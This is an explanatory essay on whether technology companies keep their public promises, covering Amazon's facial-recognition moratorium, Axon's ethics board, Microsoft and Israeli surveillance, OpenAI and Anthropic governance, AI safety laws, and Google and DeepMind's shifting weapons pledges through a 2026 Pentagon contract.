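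In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium on police use of facial recognition "until further notice". The campaigner Evan Greer, quoted in Common Dreams' *Amazon Extends Moratorium on Police Use of Facial Recognition Tech* (2021), pointed out that the company could "flip the switch" and end the moratorium at any time. It apparently hasn't, as the terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, updated in May 2026 still contain the moratorium. It has lasted longer than many sceptics would have predicted.

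It is hard to tell what the moratorium covers. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found that the US Justice Department had listed the FBI as a Rekognition customer. Amazon denied any breach, and may be right, since the listing mentioned nudity, weapons and explosives rather than faces. But Amazon's moratorium applies to "police departments", while a neighbouring clause sets rules for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. That seems to allow an agency like the FBI to use face comparison.

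A former employee, Charles Forrest, has also claimed in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the technology to UK police. Amazon denies this, and Biometric Update had not verified Forrest's documents when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Another Biometric Update article, *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*, describes AWS staff promoting other companies' surveillance tools to American police, including one that tracks faces. This doesn't break the moratorium, which covers only Amazon's own product, but which company wrote the software may not matter to the people being tracked.

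### Counting kept promises

The IBM and Amazon examples don't show how often companies keep public promises in general. The best count concerns eight voluntary commitments, on matters such as safety testing and security, that the White House secured from seven AI companies in July 2023. Nine more companies signed later.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies that signed them had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately, and the whole team settled the 117 where the two disagreed. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, then Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13.3%.

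Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit 17%.

A zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't mean that companies broke about half their promises. Most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything, and a company might sensibly keep quiet about its security. The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the questions about watermarking them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

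Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also quotes a complaint that even when companies say they have tested a model thoroughly, "we don't actually know the results". The study also can't show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models.

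The pledges were vague, which made them harder to score. The companies promised to "empower" their safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to decide what that meant before they could score it. They initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers, which is a good reason to write criteria that people can check.

The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to count. Sixteen companies, later joined by four others, promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by February 2025. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, or 60% of the signatories. Unlike the White House study, this count requires little judgement, but a company passes by publishing almost anything. None of those twelve policies scored above 35% overall in the 2025 evaluation.

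### Advisory boards

A company can let outsiders examine its plans before it acts. Axon, which makes Tasers and supplies most American police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could recommend that Axon drop a product and could make its views public, but Axon did not have to follow its advice.

For several years this worked fairly well. In 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it "at this time". The board also persuaded the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

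In spring 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. It had spent more than a year considering a proposal for police to use the drones where they might otherwise fire a gun. On 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a different plan, which was to station such drones in schools and other public places, with constant camera surveillance. The board had never considered this use. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes a member who "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

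Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned four days later. In *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they accepted that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but they could not accept that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. The immediate result was that Axon halted its plans for a Taser drone, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

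Axon had been prepared to ignore the board's vote, but it stopped when the members resigned publicly. An advisory board's strongest power may therefore be to embarrass the company by resigning, which it can do only once. By the time The Markup wrote about the resignations in 2023, Axon had bought a company that makes military drones.

In December 2025 Axon returned to facial recognition too. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that could match faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. The roughly 50 officers taking part didn't see the matches, which trained staff reviewed later. *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) argued that the technology had become much more accurate and called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a launch.

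This is the right sort of reason for a change. The board had objected that the technology was unreliable, so its members might well have accepted good evidence that it had improved. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board before resigning, told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations and that he would want to see more evidence. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, which carries the interview, also reports that Axon admits distance, lighting and angle can make the systems less accurate for people with darker skin.

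Smith said that a newer Ethics & Equity Advisory Council had contributed "insights", but he didn't say whether it had approved the trial or could have stopped it. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a fault had stopped the matching for a week and that Alberta's privacy commissioner had warned that the police lacked approval for the trial. The police replied that they had to submit a privacy assessment but didn't need permission. They were still due to report on the results when the article appeared.

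### Terms of service

A company has more direct power over its customers when a rule is part of the terms they accept, because it can cut off anyone who breaks the rule. But the company decides whether to look for breaches and can usually rewrite the terms, so the terms bind customers much more than the company.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbade using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company had said that it had reviewed the matter and found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. It announced a new review nine days after the article.

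On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, emphasised that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what to offer its customers. The review had found preliminary evidence that supported the reporting, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025).

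Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Smith's explanation that the reviewers used Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents and emails. Microsoft didn't read the intercepted material. That's encouraging for a supplier who can't inspect a customer's data, because bills and emails can reveal a good deal. But Microsoft had those records before August and needed journalists to tell it what to look for.

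The cut-off came 50 days after the article. Within days of publication, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the calls out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces this part of The Guardian's story and notes that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. Microsoft had ended its part in the surveillance, as Rotblat ended his in the bomb, but the surveillance could continue elsewhere.

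Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a letter published in October in which a group of human rights organisations asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The organisations could only ask, because they weren't parties to the contract.

### Promises made in a sale

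The founders of a company have unusual bargaining power just before they sell it. They can write a promise into the contract, with a penalty for breaking it, if the buyer wants the company enough to agree.

Facebook agreed in February 2014 to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising, and Koum assured users that no ads would interrupt their messages. Acton later told Forbes that, under the contract, if Facebook began making money from WhatsApp without the founders' consent, the founders would immediately receive all the shares they otherwise had to wait four years for.

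This was almost a complete tripwire, with a condition, an expensive response and two people with a strong reason to enforce it. It failed because of the word "implementing". When Facebook started working on advertising and Acton invoked the clause, the company's lawyers replied that it was only exploring ways to make money and hadn't begun "implementing" them. Acton could have sued, but instead he left in 2017 and gave up shares worth about $850 million. Koum announced his departure the following year, and after that none of the people in charge had made the original promise.

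WhatsApp began showing ads in June 2025, on a separate tab from people's private chats, so Meta (formerly Facebook) can say that the ads don't interrupt anyone's messages. WhatsApp's founders may deserve some credit for the eleven-year delay, but Meta also had plenty of other places to sell ads.

In April 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission warned Facebook and WhatsApp that they had to honour WhatsApp's existing privacy promises. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook, and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of Facebook using the data for advertising.

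During the European Commission's review of the sale, Facebook had said that it couldn't reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. The Commission later found that this was possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, well under 1% of the purchase price, and let the merger stand. The fine was for misleading the Commission, not for breaking its word to WhatsApp's users. DeepMind's founders also relied on promises made in a sale when they joined Google in 2014.

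### Charters and trustees

Founders who don't want to depend on a buyer can build a promise into the company's structure by giving control to people legally bound to serve its mission. These people can dismiss the executives, which gives them much more power than Axon's board, at least formally.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a company in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control, and investors' returns were capped. In June 2023 Sam Altman told Bloomberg that people shouldn't trust any one person here and that the board's ability to fire him was important.

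That November the board did fire Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it but giving no details. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Many of the staff stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors clearly had the power to fire him, but the company would have been nearly worthless without its staff.

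In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. Under the structure it completed in October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company and could appoint and remove its directors. The new structure also removed the limit on investors' returns.

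Delaware's attorney general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must give notice before it makes major changes to its governance. These are real powers, but nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company when the deal closed. Directors who came under pressure at the company would be unlikely to act independently at the Foundation.

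Still, the attorneys general got OpenAI to keep something valuable that it had planned to give up. They had an advantage over the 2023 board because they didn't need OpenAI's employees to keep working for them.

Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors, with their share of the board growing over time to a majority. They picked Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

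A large enough majority of shareholders can vote to change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, complained in 2024 that Anthropic hadn't published the size of that majority. Without that figure, outsiders couldn't tell whether a few large investors could override the trustees.

The trust also works slowly. It can replace directors who weaken a safeguard, but it can't stop them from weakening it. Under Anthropic's earlier safety policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust. So when the company rewrote the policy in 2026, the trustees could give advice and rely on the directors they had chosen, but they had no veto. If they had objected privately and failed, the public would not have been able to tell.

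### Laws that enforce published promises

Until recently, an AI company that published a safety policy could abandon it and face little more than criticism. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changes this for developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including misleading statements about compliance.

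Each company still writes its own framework and can change it. If the change is significant, the company must publish the new version and explain the reason within 30 days. The law may encourage vagueness, since a company that promises more gives the attorney general more to enforce. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers, so the publicity probably matters more than the money.

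An early dispute showed how much still depends on the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities "High", and the group read the company's framework as requiring certain safeguards against misbehaviour by any model at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework was ambiguous. The Midas Project couldn't take the matter to court, because only the attorney general can enforce that part of the law.

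The European Union gives companies less freedom to set their own terms. Its AI Act imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act's duties still apply to it.

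Under the safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept from its most capable models and promises not to proceed if the risk is higher. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A developer that revises its own framework is still bound by the Act.

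New York has passed a similar law to California's, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

None of this does much to enforce a developer's promise to stay out of weapons or surveillance. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, and its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company that breaks its own red line on military customers may face angry staff and bad press, but these laws don't make anyone responsible for stopping it.

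### Structures or trusted leaders

Some people conclude from this history that others should have to trust a company as little as possible. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to regulate AI companies instead. Turner's draft is an attempt to do something similar inside a company.

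Others think that boards fail exactly when people need them, so it's better to have a trustworthy person in charge. Their best evidence is OpenAI's board, which had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the staff followed him anyway. A leader also knows the business better than an outside committee and can act sooner. Microsoft's executives cut off Unit 8200 even though nobody could have ordered them to. Rick Smith argues similarly that Axon should be the company exploring facial recognition because of its "reputation and practice of pausing when appropriate".

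That's hard to accept from the man who announced the school drones. Outsiders also can't tell in advance which leaders will hold firm, and a good leader can leave, as WhatsApp's founders did. The experiments on escalation suggest that even an honest executive is badly placed to judge a project they approved.

Advocates of trusted leaders are right that no structure works without people willing to use it. The disagreement is partly about why OpenAI's board lost. If any board would have lost to a popular chief executive backed by investors, structures inside a company do little to hold it to its criteria. If the directors lost because they never explained themselves to the staff, a better-prepared board might win. One case can't settle this, but the planned share sale makes the first explanation more plausible.

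A company can require both its leader and its board to agree before it drops a rule. Suppose there's a 30% chance that the leader would abandon the rule under pressure and a 60% chance that the board would. Assuming their decisions are independent, the chance of losing the rule is 72% if either can drop it alone and 18% if both must agree. In practice, the same contract or investors would put pressure on both, so the second figure would be higher, but it couldn't exceed 30%. Even a fairly weak board is worth having if the rule can't change without its consent, unless the leader becomes less careful because the board is there. The drawback is that the board will sometimes block a good change.

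Whose agreement a company needs therefore matters more than how many committees it has. Axon didn't need its board's agreement. OpenAI had to negotiate with the attorneys general because they could have taken it to court.

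## Google and DeepMind on weapons, 2014 to 2026

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the London AI company still had money in the bank and could have sold to someone else. Its founders used that advantage to get two promises from Google, one about military use of their technology and one about an ethics board. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, for "any lawful government purpose". Google made several other promises about weapons in between and kept some of them for years.

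### The terms of the sale

Neither company has published the sale contract, so outsiders rely on what people have said about it. Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?* quotes Hassabis, almost two years after the sale, as saying "We had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications." The quote doesn't make clear whether Google had signed a ban or DeepMind had simply adopted one. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a pledge by Google that nobody would ever use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo put this to Hassabis as a term of a signed contract, Hassabis didn't dispute it. Neither account mentions a penalty, although WhatsApp's founders had one written into their own sale contract a month later.

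The founders seem to have cared a lot about the ethics board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that as far as he knew, Google's offer wasn't the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board". The public learned of the board only through a leak. In January 2016, Hassabis said that the board was "progressing very well", but that its purpose for the time being was to educate its own members. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still wouldn't say who was on it or whether it had officially met. According to later accounts, it met once, in 2015, and then lapsed.

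The board may have been powerful on paper. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), reports that in the year before the sale the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. One of Hodson's sources said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another said all three founders sat on the board.

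If that's right, the founders had secured a say over a technology that didn't exist yet. The agreement, as Hodson describes it, would not have covered an ordinary program that helped an army read aerial photographs, the first kind of military AI that Google sold.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Castelino (2018) explains in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that the work could have improved the targeting of drone strikes.

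The following spring, more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter asking Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* reproduces part of the letter. About a dozen people resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter, according to The Intercept (2018).

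On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven." She explained that it had always been an 18-month contract, due to end in March 2019 (Fortune, 2018). Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, so the work went on for another nine months. Google then did not renew it, as Greene had said, and Palantir took over.

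### "Applications we will not pursue"

Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", it listed four things it would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
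2. Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injuring them.
3. Technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google said it would go on working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue.

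Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, was unimpressed. The second item is much more definite than "no harmful military use", but it's hard to say whether it would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels trucks in a video doesn't injure anyone, but if an officer uses the labels to decide which truck to bomb, the software has arguably helped directly. Since the rule doesn't settle the case that prompted it, someone has to decide how it applies, and Google didn't name anyone in its post. Google also didn't explain how it could change the list, beyond mentioning a general "willingness to adapt our approach".

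The principles affected what Google sold, at least at first. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The missing certifications make it hard to know how much business the principles cost Google.

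### The weapons pledge

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Meyer (2018) reports in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* that more than 2,400 individuals signed. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its co-founders, including Hassabis and Shane Legg, also signed, as did Jeff Dean, who then led AI research at Google.

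This pledge covers fewer weapons than Google's principles but more ways of helping to build or use them. A person can "support" a weapon without designing it, and the pledge does not mention principal purpose. Each signer had made the promise personally, so Google could not rewrite it, and only the signers could decide what it required of them. Eight years later, some of them had to decide whether building a model for a customer who might put it in such a weapon counted as support.

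### DeepMind loses its bid for independence

DeepMind's managers spent years seeking a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google. In April 2021 they told staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds that the managers had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, unlike the neutral board Tallinn remembered, would review DeepMind's work.

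DeepMind's position had weakened since the sale. It lost £282 million in 2017, and other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, paid it £54 million for its services that year. Hodson describes Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, as sympathetic to DeepMind, but Page stepped down in December 2019. Hassabis could still have left and probably taken a lot of researchers with him, because many were more loyal to him than to Google. But he wanted to build AGI, and he would have lost access to Google's computers if he left.

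Hassabis concluded that he should stop negotiating over governance structures and build trust with Google's leaders. He doubted that a board would do the right thing in a crisis, and thought he could do more good by having a say in decisions himself. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of both.

### Removing the prohibitions

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced new AI principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post whose full title mentioned an annual report. The new principles omitted the entire list of applications that Google had said it would not pursue. Hassabis and Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They presented the new principles, organised around innovation, responsibility and collaboration,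 but didn't mention that the old ones had ruled out weapons.

Google therefore announced the change without saying what it had removed, which was the most important part. Readers had to compare the two versions to find out, much as Computer Weekly had to compare copies of Amazon's terms of service.

Google kept two promises from the old list, to respect international law and human rights and to go ahead only where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. In 2018 that balancing test had been one of four restrictions, and the second forbade a weapon whatever its benefits. Since 2025 the balancing test has applied to weapons too.

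### The 2026 contract

Google had already started selling more to the military. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* lists the main steps. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that runs on Gemini. In March 2026 Google gave the Pentagon's three million personnel AI agents for unclassified work.

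Google next agreed to classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google and the Pentagon signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, and that Google described it as an amendment to its existing contract. The deal gives the Pentagon access to Gemini through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the model.

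Google hasn't published the contract, but journalists have quoted parts of it. According to those excerpts, Gemini isn't meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lawyers who have looked at this wording say it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. "Should not" expresses a wish, and nobody has defined "appropriate". The sentence can be read as accepting mass surveillance of Americans if humans oversee it. It offers no protection to people in other countries.

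Google also reportedly agreed that it can't veto any lawful use and that it will adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to give a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's lacked, but added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and the unpublished terms could undermine that guarantee.

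Even a firm prohibition would have been hard to enforce, because Google can't see how soldiers use Gemini on classified networks.

#### The letter from staff

On the day Google signed, more than 580 employees sent a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. The signers included over 20 directors and vice-presidents, and about a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They argued that the only safe course was to "reject any classified workloads", because Google couldn't check how the military used its models. By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, but didn't mention the deal. The researcher said many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal.

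A bigger protest had worked in 2018. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise, and that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. OpenAI and xAI had also already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing. Google's managers could argue in 2026 that refusing would endanger the business, an argument that would have been much weaker during the Maven dispute.

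#### The drone contest

On 11 February 2026, Google told the government that it was pulling out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It had advanced in the contest before withdrawing. Google cited a lack of "resourcing", but according to The Next Web, Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

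This is good evidence that somebody at Google can still stop a weapons project. It also suggests that Google now wouldn't build a system for commanding drones, but would supply a general model to a customer who might use it for that. The 2018 principles similarly required Google to consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or developing custom solutions. A lawyer could therefore argue that the old weapons clause would have allowed the classified contract, because injuring people isn't Gemini's "principal purpose".

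But the review protects outsiders less than a published rule would, because a company that hides its refusals can reverse them without anyone noticing. Nobody outside Google knew about the review until Bloomberg reported it, and Google gave a different reason for withdrawing.

### What Google promised and what happened

| Promise | Who could enforce it | What changed | Did Google announce the change? |
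|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: no military use of DeepMind's technology | Perhaps DeepMind's founders, under an unpublished contract | By 2025 Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces | No. Hassabis discussed it when a journalist asked |
| 2014: a neutral ethics board | Perhaps the board itself, over AGI | It lapsed, and a board made up mostly of Google executives took over reviews | No. The press reported it |
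| June 2018: no follow-on to Maven | Google's managers, under pressure from staff | Nothing. The contract ran out in 2019 | No change to announce |
| June 2018: no weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Google | It removed both prohibitions in February 2025 | It announced new principles but didn't spell out what it had removed |
| July 2018: no support for lethal autonomous weapons | Each signer | The wording is the same, but Google accepted terms that don't bar such weapons | No change to announce |
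| April 2026: Gemini "should not be used" for some purposes | Apparently nobody outside the government | Nothing so far | Google confirmed the deal to reporters but didn't tell staff clearly |

Google kept its promise about Maven, which covered one named contract and was easy to check, and the staff who had demanded it were watching. By contrast, Google could rewrite its AI Principles on its own, and hardly anyone outside the company knew exactly what the 2014 DeepMind terms said.

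### Google's reasons

Ten days after Google removed the prohibitions, Hassabis defended the decision in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). "Western democratic values are under threat," he said, and Google was "duty bound" to help where it was especially able to. He had in mind defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI. He also said powerful models were now widely available, whereas a few years earlier only a handful of companies had them.

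Hassabis still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but pointed out that some countries were building them anyway. He was comfortable that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh the trade-offs.

In April, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition to get the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied. He said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democracy would win. He added that working with governments also helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He insisted that "Nothing's changed about our principles", saying they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

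The case for helping democracies is serious. Russia invaded Ukraine after Google wrote its principles, and someone who opposed all military work in 2018 could reasonably have changed their mind. If the best AI companies refuse to work with elected governments, those governments will have to use worse systems or buy from companies with fewer scruples. A leader who stays may also be able to stop particular projects, and perhaps the drone contest is an example.

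### The critics' reply

Critics can accept all of that and still object to what Google did. The 2018 principles let Google work with the military on cybersecurity and didn't rule out defending people against biological attacks, so Google could have done the work that Hassabis called a duty without dropping its ban on weapons. It could also have offered the Pentagon a contract that allowed some uses and forbade others, as Turner's draft did.

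The argument about competition wasn't new either. The Intercept reported that in 2018, while Google's staff were protesting against Maven, a Pentagon advisory board was already comparing the race for military AI to the 1940s race for nuclear weapons. Competition had become more intense by 2025, but Google knew about that pressure when it promised in 2018 to resist it.

The claim that nothing has changed is harder to defend. Hassabis is right that the balancing test was there from the beginning, but so was a flat ban on weapons, and he co-wrote the post that replaced it. Turner objected that a promise to weigh pros and cons isn't a principle. The classified contract makes the problem worse, because Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of a use it never hears about.

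Critics point out that Hassabis had a seat at the table in April 2026 and the contract still contained no binding limits on weapons or surveillance. His defenders could reply that the terms might have been worse without him, or that he was saving his influence for decisions about AGI. Nobody outside the company can check either claim, and an executive with no influence could say the same.

The harm from this contract may also be smaller than the wording suggests, at least for now. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that models like Gemini were too large and slow to run inside a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, since AI companies will find it difficult to ask for stricter terms once they have better models. But current models can already help analyse intelligence and sort through data about people, which is also a concern.

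### When a tripwire set in 2014 would have been crossed

Suppose DeepMind's founders had turned the military condition into a tripwire:

> If any military or intelligence agency uses technology that DeepMind built, we will say so publicly and leave unless Google stops it within ninety days.

Project Maven probably wouldn't have met this condition, because Google supplied the AI and the public reports don't connect DeepMind's technology with the project. A condition that covered all of Google's AI would have been met in September 2017, but the founders would have been unlikely to get such a broad condition from a company so much larger than theirs.

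It is hard to say exactly when the condition was met after Maven. Google's cloud business began offering DeepMind's speech-generating software in 2018, so an army that rented Google's servers could have used it to read out a training manual. Read literally, the condition would have covered that use, though hardly anyone would have wanted the founders to resign over it. In April 2025, Perrigo wrote that Google was selling DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli armed forces. The launch of GenAI.mil in December 2025 removed any doubt, since it supplied DeepMind's main model to the Pentagon. The condition would therefore have been met at least four months before the classified deal that caused the protests, and probably years before.

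The founders would have done better with a tripwire about the ethics board. They could have promised to act if Google hadn't appointed a majority of outsiders within a year, or if the board went six months without meeting. If the later accounts are right, that condition would have been met by 2016, just before DeepMind became famous for beating one of the world's best Go players. The founders could have checked this without knowing anything about Google's customers, because they sat on the board themselves. They might still have stayed, but they would have had to decide while Google badly wanted to keep them.

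### A slide or a change of policy?

This history can be read as twelve years of small concessions. The Next Web takes roughly this view of the steps since 2018 and calls each of them "individually defensible". Google went from cloud services to a chatbot, then to agents and classified networks, and the last contract was formally an amendment to an earlier one.

The dates fit a deliberate change better than gradual drift. Google kept its published ban on weapons for six years and eight months without weakening it, then removed it in a day. Two senior people signed the announcement and gave reasons for it. It came two weeks after a new American government took office, when other AI developers had already begun to relax their rules on military work. Google then went from launching a chatbot for the Pentagon to signing a classified contract in under five months, after the Pentagon had demanded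 "any lawful use" from all its AI suppliers. These steps followed the customer's timetable, which doesn't usually happen when people are slowly getting used to something.

Hassabis's interview with Perrigo supports the same conclusion. Perrigo described the whole change, from the 2014 condition to sales to armed forces, in one question, and Hassabis seemed neither surprised nor sorry. He had an argument ready, whereas Feynman had none when he looked back at Los Alamos. This isn't conclusive, because Hassabis had been defending the new principles for two months and would have prepared for the question. A person can also drift into a position and find reasons for it only later.

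Google may have drifted gradually before then. It won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022, while the ban was still in force, and its business with armed forces had been growing for years by the time it removed the ban. Its managers may have found the ban easy to remove because doing so changed so little of what they were already doing. Without internal memos from those years, nobody outside Google can tell whether they saw the contract as a step towards classified work or as another cloud deal.

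The DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping that people had moved on after the outcry over OpenAI's deal and would accept such contracts as "the new normal". If so, Google's leaders chose the new policy deliberately and are counting on everyone else, including their staff, to get used to it.

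## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's terms

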